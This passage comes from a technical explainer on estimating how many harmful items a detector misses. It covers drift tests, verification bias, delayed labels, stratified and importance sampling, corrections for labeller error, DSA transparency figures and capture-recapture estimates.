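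In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Raj Shekhar Singh (2026) measured false alarms in a simulated month of daily monitoring, using about 30,000 census records with 14 features, such as age. In the runs without drift, each day's batch was a random sample of the same records, so every alarm was false. In other runs, recorded ages rose gradually over ten days, by up to 5, 10, 15 or 20 years. The study compared five tests, including least-squares density difference (LSDD), which is related to MMD. The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm for four batch sizes, then the share of drift days on which each test detected the smallest and largest shifts.

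| Test | 50 items | 100 items | 150 items | 200 items | 5-year shift detected | 20-year shift detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

With batches of 50, PSI raised an alarm every day, which sampling noise can explain. With ten bins, the PSI of an unchanged feature averages about 9 divided by the number of items, or 0.18 for 50 items. Singh's alarm threshold was 0.2, and at least one of 14 features will almost always cross it. With batches of 100, PSI raised 29 alarms in 30 days. The average at that size is only 0.09, so noise alone should not cause that many, and the way the software handles nearly empty bins may have added to them. From 300 items upwards,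 PSI raised no false alarms.

MMD with its default settings had few false alarms, but it did not detect the drift on any day at any of the four sizes. A similarity measure that covers all 14 features can easily miss a change in one of them, and a kernel chosen for the data might have done better.

The paper also reports that Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but its tables contradict this. For KS, MMD and LSDD, the counts with and without correction are identical at every batch size from 50 to 500. The stated corrected significance level, 0.007, is about twice 0.05/14. The uncorrected counts are also suspiciously low, since even one test a day at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false alarms a month. Both sets of results may come from the same setting. This is a small study on one dataset, with five runs per configuration, and the figures for PSI are its most useful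 result.

Sequential tests avoid the problem of repeated looks by accumulating evidence from one item to the next. The simplest kind keeps a running total that starts at 1. Suppose an operator tolerates a miss rate of 10% and regularly obtains labels for some harmful items. Each missed item multiplies the total by 2.8, and each caught item multiplies it by 0.8. If the miss rate is exactly 10%, the total stays level on average, because 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. If the miss rate is 10% or lower, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often or how long the operator looks. If the miss rate jumps to 40%, a total that stands at 1 will typically reach 20 after about 11 labelled harmful items. If it rises only to 20%, reaching 20 takes around 110 items.

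*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) develops more general tests that go off only when a model's errors become more frequent or more serious. They limit the false-alarm rate even if the traffic keeps drifting, and they can work with labels that arrive late or cover only some items. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with estimates from a second model and raises an alarm when high estimates become significantly more common. This reduces alarms over harmless changes. But the second model learned from past errors, so it may also miss a new kind of harmful item.

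### Why a rare class can change unnoticed

Some harmful changes cannot be seen in the inputs. In the first section's example, criminals began spreading malware through a file-sharing site that office workers also used. If the harmful messages have the same features as the ordinary ones they replace, no test based only on features or scores can detect the change.

Solozobov tested four label-free drift measures, including PSI and KS, on 1.37 million loans from 2008 to 2018, using a credit model trained on the first year. He switched the recorded outcome, repaid or defaulted, for up to 25% of the loans and left everything else unchanged. All four measures gave exactly the same readings as before because none of them uses outcomes. In the unaltered data, borrowers and lending standards changed so much over the decade that all four measures were above their alarm thresholds every year from 2012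 onwards, so the alarms could no longer warn of new changes.

Even when new harmful items look completely different from old ones, they may be too few to matter in the total. Let p be the prevalence of harmful items, G the distribution of harmless ones, H the distribution of the old harmful items and H′ that of the new. If every harmful item changes and nothing else does, then

- traffic before = (1 − p)G + pH
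- traffic after = (1 − p)G + pH′
- difference = p(H′ − H)

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of items. It can't exceed 1, which it reaches when the old and new harmful items don't overlap. The distance for the traffic as a whole therefore can't exceed p.

On the imaginary day, harmful items make up 0.1% of traffic (p = 0.001), so changes in them can shift the share in any bin or score range by at most 0.1 percentage points. The KS statistic can rise by at most 0.001, about half the rise needed for significance with a million items in each window. If all the harmful items move from one bin holding 10% of traffic to another of the same size, the PSI is 0.00002, which is 1/5,000 of the lowest usual threshold. Even an ideal classifier could tell old items from new with only 50.05% accuracy.

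More data helps, but the amounts are large. To detect a rise from a share a to a share b with 5% significance and 80% power, each window needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)²

items. For a bin that goes from 10% to 10.1% of traffic, that is 1.4 million. A service with a million items a day would need almost a day and a half of traffic for each window, and one with 10,000 items a day would need about 140 days. Harmless traffic would also have to stay constant to within a fraction of 0.1 percentage points, which is unlikely even between a weekday and a weekend.

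The numbers are far smaller if the new items land in a bin that was empty before. Six items there, against none in a reference window of the same size, are significant at the 5% level, and a window of about 8,000 items will contain at least six with 80% probability. The test must have such a bin, though, and must correct for all the other bins it checks. The PSI formula would divide by zero for a bin with no reference items, so software has to substitute a small number. And if attackers make their items look ordinary, those items will land in the fullest bins rather than an empty one.

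The presence or absence of a drift alarm therefore does not show whether the detector is missing more threats. The unfamiliar toolchain in the first section would set off most drift tests, but it caused false alarms rather than misses. Kalný and colleagues looked for a closer link between drift and performance. They trained decision trees on successive periods of Windows malware data, measured how much the trees' rules changed, and compared this with the change in accuracy in the following period. Only one of the configurations they tried, which used two-month periods and one particular measure of change, gave a positive correlation for every pair of malware families.

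### Testing where harmful items are concentrated

How far the distribution can move depends on prevalence, so a test is more sensitive when it covers a part of the traffic where harmful items are more common. The flagged items are an obvious choice, because 8.3% of them are harmful on the imaginary day, compared with 0.1% of all traffic. If attackers switched to a new kind of item that the detector still flagged at the same rate, a bin holding 10% of flagged items could grow to about 18%. A test can detect that change with fewer than 300 flagged items per window, and the detector flags almost 11,000 a day.

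It also helps to track the number of flags. Suppose most of the new items get through, and recall drops from 90% to 10%. The detector then raises 10,090 flags a day instead of 10,890, a drop that an operator could detect with about 255,000 items per window. But flags would fall by almost as much if recall stayed at 90% and most of the attackers left.

Items that score just below the threshold deserve a separate test, because slightly altered versions of known attacks often end up there. If 1% of the items in that band are harmful, a complete change in them could raise one bin's share from 10% to 11%, and about 15,000 items per window would be enough to detect it. The test will miss harmful items that score far below the threshold, because they fall outside the band.

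Operators can also divide traffic into subgroups, for example by file type, language or age of the sending account. If 0.1% of all mail is harmful and all of it arrives with one type of attachment, found in 1% of the mail, then 10% of the mail in that subgroup is harmful. *Learning Unbiased Cluster Descriptors for Interpretable Imbalanced Concept Drift Detection* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding subgroups automatically when nobody knows the right ones beforehand. The method sorts the reference items into clusters of similar items, learns a boundary around each cluster, and reports drift when more than 20% of the new items assigned to a cluster fall outside its boundary.

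The tests of the new method used 14 datasets in which the largest cluster was 15 times the size of the smallest and the drift affected the small clusters. Half of the batches had drifted, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Six existing methods averaged between 50% and 55%, and two versions of the new method averaged 73%. One version was right more than 99% of the time on two of the seven real datasets, but on four others neither version got above 55%.

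A ratio of 15 to 1 is also mild compared with the 999 to 1 ratio at a prevalence of 0.1%. Most of the batches in these tests had 500 items, which at that prevalence would mean about one harmful item for every two batches. Clustering can't find a group that small, so an operator would need much larger batches or a first step that removes most of the harmless traffic. Each additional subgroup also requires another test, which means more false alarms or a stricter threshold.

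A drift test can also help choose which items to label. Rabanser and colleagues suggest taking the items that an old-versus-new classifier most confidently classifies as new, having an expert label them, and checking how often the deployed model is wrong about them. A high error rate means the change is probably harmful. For a detector of rare items, most of these items may be harmless novelties, such as a new newsletter or a software update. Labelling only the items the detector did not flag would focus the experts' time on possible misses.

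## Why are missed detections hard to count?

An operator can count misses directly by having people judge items the detector did not flag. But reviewers spend most of their time on flagged items, and misses are so rare among the rest that a sample of thousands may contain none. Even when someone checks an item, its true label can arrive weeks late or change afterwards.

### Reviewers mostly see flagged items

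On the imaginary day in the first section, reviewers who check every flag find 900 harmful items and 9,990 harmless ones. The 100 misses are somewhere among the 989,110 items that nobody opens. The reviewers can calculate precision, and they can get very close to the false-positive rate by assuming that every unflagged item is harmless, because 100 misses barely change a total of almost a million. But they can't calculate the miss rate, because checking flags doesn't show how many harmful items were missed in addition to the 900 caught.

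Operators may not even check every flag. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that fraud investigators have time to check only some of their alerts.

Recall computed from reviewed items alone is too high, because reviewers have seen most of the items the model caught and hardly any of those it missed. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, which arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who screened positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) uses a made-up example in which 500 people are scanned for cancer and some then have a biopsy.

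| Scan result | People | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. Scaling the counts for people with abnormal and normal scans up to the full size of each group gives an estimated 67 of 117 cancers caught, or 57%. This correction assumes that a person's chance of having a biopsy depended only on the scan result. If doctors picked the 40 people with normal scans because of worrying symptoms, the other 360 people with normal scans probably have fewer cancers than the estimate implies.

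The same correction works only roughly for a detector. Suppose reviewers check every flag and also read 10,000 unflagged items chosen at random, where they can expect to find one miss. If 900 flags are correct, recall among the reviewed items would be 900/901, or 99.9%, when the true figure is 90%. Scaling up the sampled misses to cover all unflagged items fixes the bias, but the estimate depends heavily on whether reviewers find no misses, one or two.

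| Misses found in 10,000 | Chance | Estimated misses that day | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 99 | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 198 | 82% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 297 or more | 75% or less |

Cronin and Vickers found this problem in published research. A 2004 study of a cervical cancer test had 435 participants, of whom 122 received the definitive examination. The study reported a corrected recall of 100% because the test had missed no cases among those 122. A single missed case among them would have lowered the figure to 70%.

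Some systems label every unflagged item harmless until somebody objects. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Microsoft database of online purchases in which the fraud label stays "False" unless the cardholder's bank reverses the payment. This gives every purchase a label, but the labels for approved purchases come from a much weaker check. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a screening test look more accurate on both.

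### How many labels are enough?

Let q be the false omission rate, which is 100/989,110 on the imaginary day. If reviewers label n unflagged items at random, the share of misses they find is an estimate of q with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). About 95% of such estimates fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true value. For that margin to equal 20% of q,

1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n) = 0.2 × q

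Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = (1.96/0.2)² × (1 − q)/q = 96.04 × 9,890 ≈ 950,000

The 96 in this formula is roughly the number of misses the sample has to contain. Finding 96 misses takes about 950,000 labels when one unflagged item in 9,900 is a miss. A margin of 50% would still require about 152,000 labels.

The larger sample, 950,000 items, is 96% of the day's unflagged items. If the operator wants to know how many misses there were that day, the standard correction for sampling from a finite population reduces the sample to about 485,000. Estimating the detector's underlying rate requires the full 950,000, but the sample can be spread over many days.

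At 80 malware samples a day, the rate given earlier, an analyst would need more than 32 years to label 950,000. At ten seconds each, the same number of social media posts would still take one person 66 forty-hour weeks. Labeling costs also matter for regulation, because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation without defining the term. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) argues that it should mean precision and recall, but acknowledges that the simplest way to estimate recall can be extremely expensive. Better sampling designs can reduce the cost.

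A reviewer who finds no misses at all can still put an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is q, the chance of finding none in n items is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small q, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so the limit is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for more than 30 cases to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

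The limit is often too loose to show that a detector's miss rate is low. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged items and find no misses, the false omission rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 297 misses on the imaginary day and a miss rate of 25%. If they read only 1,000, the miss rate could be as high as 77%. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, they would need to read about 63,000 unflagged items without finding a miss.

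These calculations all assume that reviewers make no mistakes. If they wrongly judge one harmless item in 1,000 to be harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten false misses and one real one. Extrapolating from that sample would give a miss rate of about 55% instead of 10%. The true error rate may well be higher, since the two auditors who rated each Bluesky post disagreed about 9% of the time. Any apparent miss therefore needs a second, more careful check, although this won't recover real misses that the first reviewer judged harmless.

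### Labels that arrive late or change

Card fraud can take days or weeks to discover. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured the time between the first fraudulent payment on a card and the moment the card was blocked, using data from one real payment system. Only 1% of the cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. Cardholders sometimes took weeks to report payments that had raised no suspicion. The measurements cover only cards that were eventually blocked, so they leave out fraud that nobody noticed.

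Cardholders usually take nearly a month to dispute a payment, according to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020), and Li and colleagues treated Microsoft's labels as final only after 12 weeks.

Late labels can make a detector look as if it is improving. Suppose 100 fraudulent payments get through every week, and cardholders report 30 of them within a week, 60 within a month and 90 within three months. A chart drawn today would show 90 misses for the week three months ago, 60 for the week one month ago and 30 for last week, even though the detector missed 100 in each. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait for labels a "blind period" and says that fraudsters use it to adapt while keeping their payments looking legitimate.

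Malware labels are late for a different reason, which is that files wait in long queues to be analyzed. Analysts run suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated computer where the files can do no damage, and *ADAPT* (2025) attributes the queues to the daily volume of submissions.

Antivirus verdicts also change over time. *Maat* (2020) attributes the changes on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products, to products revising their verdicts and to the service adding or removing products. Haque and colleagues compared older verdicts with current ones in LAMDA, the collection of a million Android apps described earlier. Of the 21,359 apps from 2017 that had counted as malware, 1,108 (5.2%) now count as harmless. The figure was 3.2% for 2018 and below 1% for every other year. A detector that agreed perfectly with the current verdicts would have a 5.2% miss rate on the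 2017 apps if scored against the old verdicts.

The total number of harmful items also depends on the labelling rule. Haque and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus products flagged it, which gave 369,906 malicious apps. Requiring ten would have given 155,376, or 58% fewer. The same detector could have a considerably different miss rate under the two rules.

Waiting makes labels more reliable but less relevant to current attacks. *SEED* (2026), a method for keeping malware detectors up to date, cites evidence that antivirus labels can take weeks to several months to settle. Its experiments include delays of 1, 3 and 11 months before new samples enter the store of old examples used in retraining. An operator who waited 11 months to count misses would get a fairly reliable count, but it would describe the detector's performance almost a year earlier.

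### Complaints show only some of the misses

Complaints and security incidents cost less to collect than random samples, and each one may reveal a real miss. But they include only the misses that someone noticed and had a reason to report. The 2020 survey of card fraud notes that cardholders overlook some fraudulent payments and dispute some payments for reasons unrelated to fraud, such as poor-quality goods. A count of misses based on complaints can therefore be too low or too high.

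How likely a missed detection is to be reported also depends on the kind of harm. Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands money, so the victim knows about it almost at once, while spyware is designed to go unnoticed. Someone who uses a jailbreak to get a forbidden answer from a chatbot has no reason to report it.

Suppose a detector misses 50 conspicuous attacks and 50 hidden ones. Victims report 80% of the conspicuous attacks and 2% of the hidden ones, so the operator receives 40 reports of the first kind and 1 of the second. Engineers then retrain the detector on those reports, and it starts catching every conspicuous attack. Reports fall by 98%, from 41 to 1, but misses fall only by half, from 100 to 50. The operator also has almost no examples of hidden attacks to use for further retraining.

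### Low miss counts from bad detectors

A count of misses means little without the number of false alarms. In the *CITADEL* paper, Haque and colleagues compared their detector with a rival method, Chen-AL, on part of LAMDA, where Chen-AL's F1 was only 43%. Both detectors were retrained every month with new labels from analysts.

| Year | Apps tested | Chen-AL misses | Chen-AL false alarms | CITADEL misses | CITADEL false alarms |
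|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 8,652 | 586 | 167 | 439 | 178 |
| 2016 | 21,839 | 1,324 | 8,646 | 1,796 | 1,458 |
| 2017 | 19,829 | 0 | 15,557 | 525 | 354 |
| 2021 | 16,231 | 0 | 9,106 | 496 | 101 |
| 2025 | 8,933 | 0 | 8,928 | 4 | 34 |

From 2017 onwards, Chen-AL missed nothing because it had begun classifying harmless apps as malware. In 2025, it falsely flagged all but five of the apps it was tested on. Anyone comparing it with the researchers' own detector by misses alone would have chosen a useless detector. However, the researchers ran Chen-AL themselves, and a different setup might have kept it working.

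CITADEL's count of four missed detections for 2025 also looks excellent only because there was so little malware to miss. Chen-AL had no misses and 8,928 false alarms, so at most five of the 8,933 apps were malicious. CITADEL therefore missed at least 80% of the malware, though five apps are far too few to judge a detector on.

An operator would quickly notice a detector that flagged everything, but a smaller rise in false alarms is easier to overlook and can still do harm if reviewers can't keep up. At the low threshold in the first section, the detector misses 30 harmful items a day instead of 100, but it raises 50,920 flags instead of 10,890. If reviewers can still check only 10,890 flags and pick them at random, they will confirm about 207 harmful items a day, down from 900.

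### What a fall in alerts can mean

The number of flags can fall because the detector misses more or because attackers leave. Confirmed catches are also ambiguous, because they equal the number of harmful items multiplied by recall, and the operator knows neither. If catches on the imaginary day fall from 900 to 450, any of the last three rows in this table could explain the drop.

| | Harmful items | Recall | Catches | Misses |
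|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| Half the attackers leave | 500 | 90% | 450 | 50 |
| Half the attacks that used to be caught now get through | 1,000 | 45% | 450 | 550 |
| Attacks double and most get through | 2,000 | 22.5% | 450 | 1,550 |

The total number of alerts doesn't distinguish the three cases. The detector raises between 10,430 and 10,445 alerts in each, including false alarms, and its precision is always 4.3%. Yet the number of misses ranges from half the original number to more than 15 times as many. Policy changes also make trends harder to interpret. As Wei and colleagues point out, a rise in the number of hate-speech posts that a platform removes could come from more hate speech, more moderation or a new definition of what the platform forbids.

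A wrong guess can make the detector's misses more costly. Li and colleagues describe how, when the number of reported frauds fell at Microsoft, banks and human reviewers became less strict about approving purchases, which probably let more fraud through. The reviewers also found fraud harder to recognise when they saw fewer fraudulent purchases, because the patterns were less obvious.

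## How can the miss rate be estimated from a small set of labels?

On the imaginary day, a plain random sample would need about 950,000 labels to estimate the number of misses to within 20%, because almost every unflagged item is harmless. Operators can use far fewer labels if they have another source of information, such as a score that shows where misses are likely, a second detector, or a set of known harmful items. Each of these methods depends on an extra assumption or becomes less precise when attackers adapt.

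### Sampling by score

An operator can sort the unflagged items into bands, or strata, by how suspicious they look, and have reviewers label a random sample from each band. If band h holds N_h of the N unflagged items, and a share q_h of its sample turns out to be harmful, the estimated false omission rate is

q = Σ (N_h / N) × q_h

Multiplying q by N gives the estimated number of misses. Estimated recall is the number of confirmed catches divided by the sum of confirmed catches and estimated misses. A poor score wastes labels but doesn't bias the result, because people still decide which items are harmful.

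A given number of labels produces the most precise estimate when each band's share of them is proportional to N_h × √(q_h(1 − q_h)). Suppose the day's 100 misses fall into three bands as in the table, and the operator wants a 95% margin of error of ±50 misses.

| Score band | Unflagged items | Misses | Labels | Misses found, on average | Misses each find stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 60 | 6,490 | 39 | 1.5 |
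| Middle | 100,000 | 30 | 14,550 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| Low | 879,110 | 10 | 24,920 | 0.3 | 35 |

This takes about 46,000 labels, compared with 152,000 for a plain random sample. More than half of the 46,000 go to the lowest band, where reviewers will find no misses three times out of four. Each miss they do find there adds 35 to the estimated number of misses.

The saving disappears if attackers learn to make harmful items score very low. If all 100 misses were in the lowest band, the same design would still give the right estimate on average, but the margin of error would grow from ±50 to about ±116.

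Wei and colleagues tested stratified sampling on 1.7 million reader comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. At least ten people had already labelled each comment, so the researchers could hide the labels, reveal a few of them and compare the resulting estimate with the truth. As a stand-in for a moderation system, they used a filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. It removed 57,000 comments, of which 58% were toxic, but its recall was only 33% of all toxic comments. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, although a filter that removed nothing would have scored 94%.

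Of the comments the filter let through, 4.1% were toxic. This is the false omission rate, although Wei and colleagues call it the false-negative rate. The filter's miss rate was 67%.

They trained a separate classifier on 100,000 other comments and used its scores to divide the unfiltered comments into bands of equal size. The best split of labels depends on how many misses each band contains, which an operator doesn't know beforehand. They therefore labelled a small pilot sample in each band and used the results to allocate the remaining labels. They added one imaginary toxic comment and one imaginary harmless one to each pilot, so that a band with no toxic comments in its pilot would still get some of those labels.

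A plain random sample needs roughly 2,250 labels to estimate the 4.1% to within a fifth of its value, which puts recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. The best stratified designs needed up to half as many labels, while poor designs did no better than random sampling. When toxic comments were rarer, adding more bands didn't help because each band had too few pilot labels.

### What platforms report under the Digital Services Act

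The study responded to the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to report the accuracy and "possible rate of error" of automated moderation but defines neither. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has since introduced reporting templates, which apply from July 2025 and require accuracy, precision and recall for each moderation system. Its instructions mention the miss rate and the false omission rate as further examples. They ask for these figures "for automatically removed content", which is confusing for recall, because recall depends on what the system failed to remove. Platforms choose how to calculate the figures and must describe their method.

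Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first figures published under these rules, which cover the second half of 2025. Five appear below, and the last column is calculated from the other three. Precision and recall together give the number of errors per correct catch, and accuracy then gives the share of tested items that broke the rules.

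| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% (rounded) | 96% | 52% | at most 1% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | over 100% |

A system that removed nothing would match YouTube's accuracy of 98.9% if 1.1% of items broke the rules. A recall of 0.15% may reflect an unusual definition more than a failing detector. If 96% of the items in TikTok's test broke the rules, they can't have been a random sample of posts. They may have come mostly from posts that someone had already flagged, in which case the 93.8% figure would be subject to the verification bias described in the previous section. No single set of items could produce Snapchat's three figures, which might be averages over different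 systems.

The higher recall figures in this table are therefore not evidence that X, TikTok and Snapchat miss less than Facebook. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy calls the accuracy information that platforms have published under the Act so far "essentially meaningless". He points out that platforms could do much better by sampling their own traffic and having people judge it.

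### Sampling by exposure and risk

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses a small set of labels to estimate what share of each day's views went to content that broke a given policy. A violating image with a million views therefore counts a million times as much as one with a single view. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which had then been running for over a year.

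Instead of sorting items into a few bands, the system gives every item its own chance of selection, a method known as importance sampling. In the usual setting, the chance is proportional to the item's views C multiplied by a risk score s from Pinterest's existing safety models. A small constant added to the score ensures that even items with a very low score have some chance. A language model then labels each sampled item as violating (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). If p is an item's chance of selection on each draw, the Hansen-Hurwitz estimate of prevalence is

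prevalence = Σ (C × Y / p) ÷ Σ (C / p)

with both sums taken over the sampled items. Dividing by p undoes the uneven selection. Since p is roughly proportional to C × s, each sampled item ends up with a weight of about 1/s.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 sampled items have a risk score of 0.5, and 20 of them are violating. The other 500 have a score of 0.01, and one of them is violating. The raw share of violating items is 2.1%. After weighting each item by the inverse of its score, the estimate is (20 × 2 + 1 × 100) ÷ (500 × 2 + 500 × 100), or 0.27%. The one low-scoring violation accounts for 100 of the 140 in the numerator, so without it in the sample, the estimate would have been 0.08%.

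For three policies, using the risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 over sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence secret, so Dobi and colleagues tested the method's precision on simulated data with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating. With 10,000 labels, using the score made the 95% interval 46% narrower. Sampling by views alone would need more than three times as many labels for the same precision.

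Sampling high-scoring items even more heavily can make the estimate less precise. When the score was raised to the fourth power, 20% of the sampled items were violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. A worse score also widened the interval, by 27% in one test and 63% in another, but didn't bias the estimate. Even in the harder test, violating items had an average score of 0.5. The simulation didn't cover attackers who push the scores of most of their items close to zero, which would make the estimate depend on the few violating items that the sample happened to catch.

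In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) estimated the F1 of image classifiers for rare categories with up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods. Their algorithm labels images in batches, using the labels so far to estimate how likely an image with a given score is to be positive and then to choose the next batch. In early rounds it samples only from the highest-scoring images, in a pool a few times larger than the set the classifier flagged. They acknowledge that this can leave out false negatives and bias the result, but found that the more precise estimate was worth it. That trade-off is reasonable for photographs of animals, where nobody is trying to make positives score low. A simpler method that labelled only the top-scoring images did badly on a collection of more than a million because it rarely reached the positives the classifier had missed.

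### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

Labelling with a language model costs Pinterest less than a tenth as much as human review, but the model's false positives can inflate the estimate just as human reviewers' mistakes do. If the true prevalence is θ, the labeller's recall is r and its false-positive rate is f, then

measured prevalence = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

With a true prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the labeller correctly identifies violations in 0.09% of views and wrongly reports them in another 0.1%. The measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

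θ = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f) = (0.0019 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.001

This recovers the true prevalence of 0.1%, but only because the example uses the exact error rates. If the operator estimated f at 0.05%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.16%. An estimate of 0.15% would give 0.04%, and an estimate of 0.2% would give a negative prevalence.

Estimating a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 harmless items with trustworthy labels, and the corrected prevalence could still range from 0.08% to 0.12%. The operator can collect these labels over many days, as long as the labeller stays the same. Cheap labels therefore reduce the number of expert labels needed, but some are still necessary.

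Error rates from a convenient test set may also be wrong for the live sample, for example if widely viewed posts are harder to judge. Pinterest therefore has people check a random part of each day's sample, drawn with known probabilities. It normally reports the uncorrected figure internally and applies the correction when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the system should detect. It is also suspicious of sudden rises, since labelling errors tend to inflate the estimate when violations are rare.

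### From prevalence to recall

Prevalence among the items that remain visible shows how much harmful material got through. To turn it into recall, an operator also needs the number of takedowns and their precision:

recall = correct takedowns ÷ (correct takedowns + visible items × prevalence among them)

On the imaginary day, recall is 900 ÷ (900 + 989,110 × 0.0101%), or 90%. Counting all 10,890 takedowns as correct would give 99.1%.

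Wei and colleagues estimated what share of personal attacks moderators removed from six Reddit forums in December 2022. They could no longer check the removed comments, so they had to assume that all of them were personal attacks, which makes their figures upper limits. The figures include removals by both people and software. In r/politics, 7% of the visible comments were personal attacks and moderators had removed 0.77% of all comments, so recall was at most about 10%. In r/legaladvice the limit was 84%, but moderators there also remove many comments for being off topic.

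The intervals they give, 9% to 11% for r/politics and 81% to 86% for r/legaladvice, look too narrow. They labelled 400 comments per forum, which works out to 28 personal attacks in r/politics and only six in r/legaladvice. Their own sample-size calculations imply intervals of roughly 8% to 14% and 78% to 93%. Stratification would have reduced the number of labels needed for a given margin of error by 15% to 42% compared with random sampling, somewhat less than in the best case on news comments. The classifier that defined the bands was trained on a different Reddit forum, which may explain some of the difference.

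The formula works only if both parts count the same thing. Pinterest's prevalence is a share of views, while takedown figures usually count items. An item that the detector blocks at upload has no views, so view-based recall requires an estimate of how many views it would have received.

### Comparing two detectors

With two detectors, an operator can estimate the misses without labelling a sample of unflagged items. Reviewers check everything that either detector flags and count the harmful items found by A (N_A), by B (N_B) and by both (N_AB). If finding an item with B makes it no more or less likely that A finds it too, A will catch the same share of B's items as of all harmful items. So N_AB/N_B = N_A/N, and the total is

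N = N_A × N_B ÷ N_AB

Biologists call this capture-recapture. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to an 1896 estimate of fish numbers and apply it to pairs of researchers who search the same literature.

Suppose detector A finds 900 harmful items, B finds 500 and both find 450. The estimated total number of harmful items is 900 × 500 ÷ 450, or 1,000. Together they found 950 different items, so both missed about 50. A missed those and the 50 that only B found, so its estimated miss rate is 10%. Treating B's catches as a test set for A gives the same answer, since A caught 450 of the 500. With only 500 confirmed catches by B, the 95% margin on A's miss rate is about ±2.6 percentage points.

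Now suppose the two detectors tend to miss the same items. A still finds 900 of the 1,000 harmful items and B still finds 500, but they have 490 in common. The estimated total falls to 918. Together, the detectors miss 90 items, but the formula gives about 8. A's apparent miss rate is 2%, when its true rate is 10%.

This can happen even when the detectors have different designs, if some items are harder for both to find. Suppose 800 items are easy, and A finds 95% of them and B 60%, while of the 200 hard ones A finds 70% and B 10%. Within each group, the detectors err independently. A again finds 900 items and B 500, but they overlap on 470, so the estimate is 957 instead of 1,000. If the operator knew which group each item belonged to, applying the formula to each group separately would give the correct 800 and 200. Items that neither detector can find would still be missing from the total.

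In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used the overlap between incomplete logs to estimate how many actions by AI agents no log had recorded, in tests where the true total was known. When three logs lost records independently in simulations, about 95% of the 95% intervals contained the true total. When losses were a fifth more common among actions that one of the logs couldn't record anyway, only 19% of the intervals did. They were barely wider than before, which makes such a failure hard to notice.

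A different kind of evidence can help a lot. In a live version of the test, two records came from software that failed at the same time, and a third came from the final state of the system. With all three records, the interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. With only the two that failed together, it did so in 10. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of problems with the data, and counting those as failures would lower the first result to 269 of 300. A detector that uses the text of a message is therefore probably better paired with one that uses the sender's behaviour than with another text classifier.

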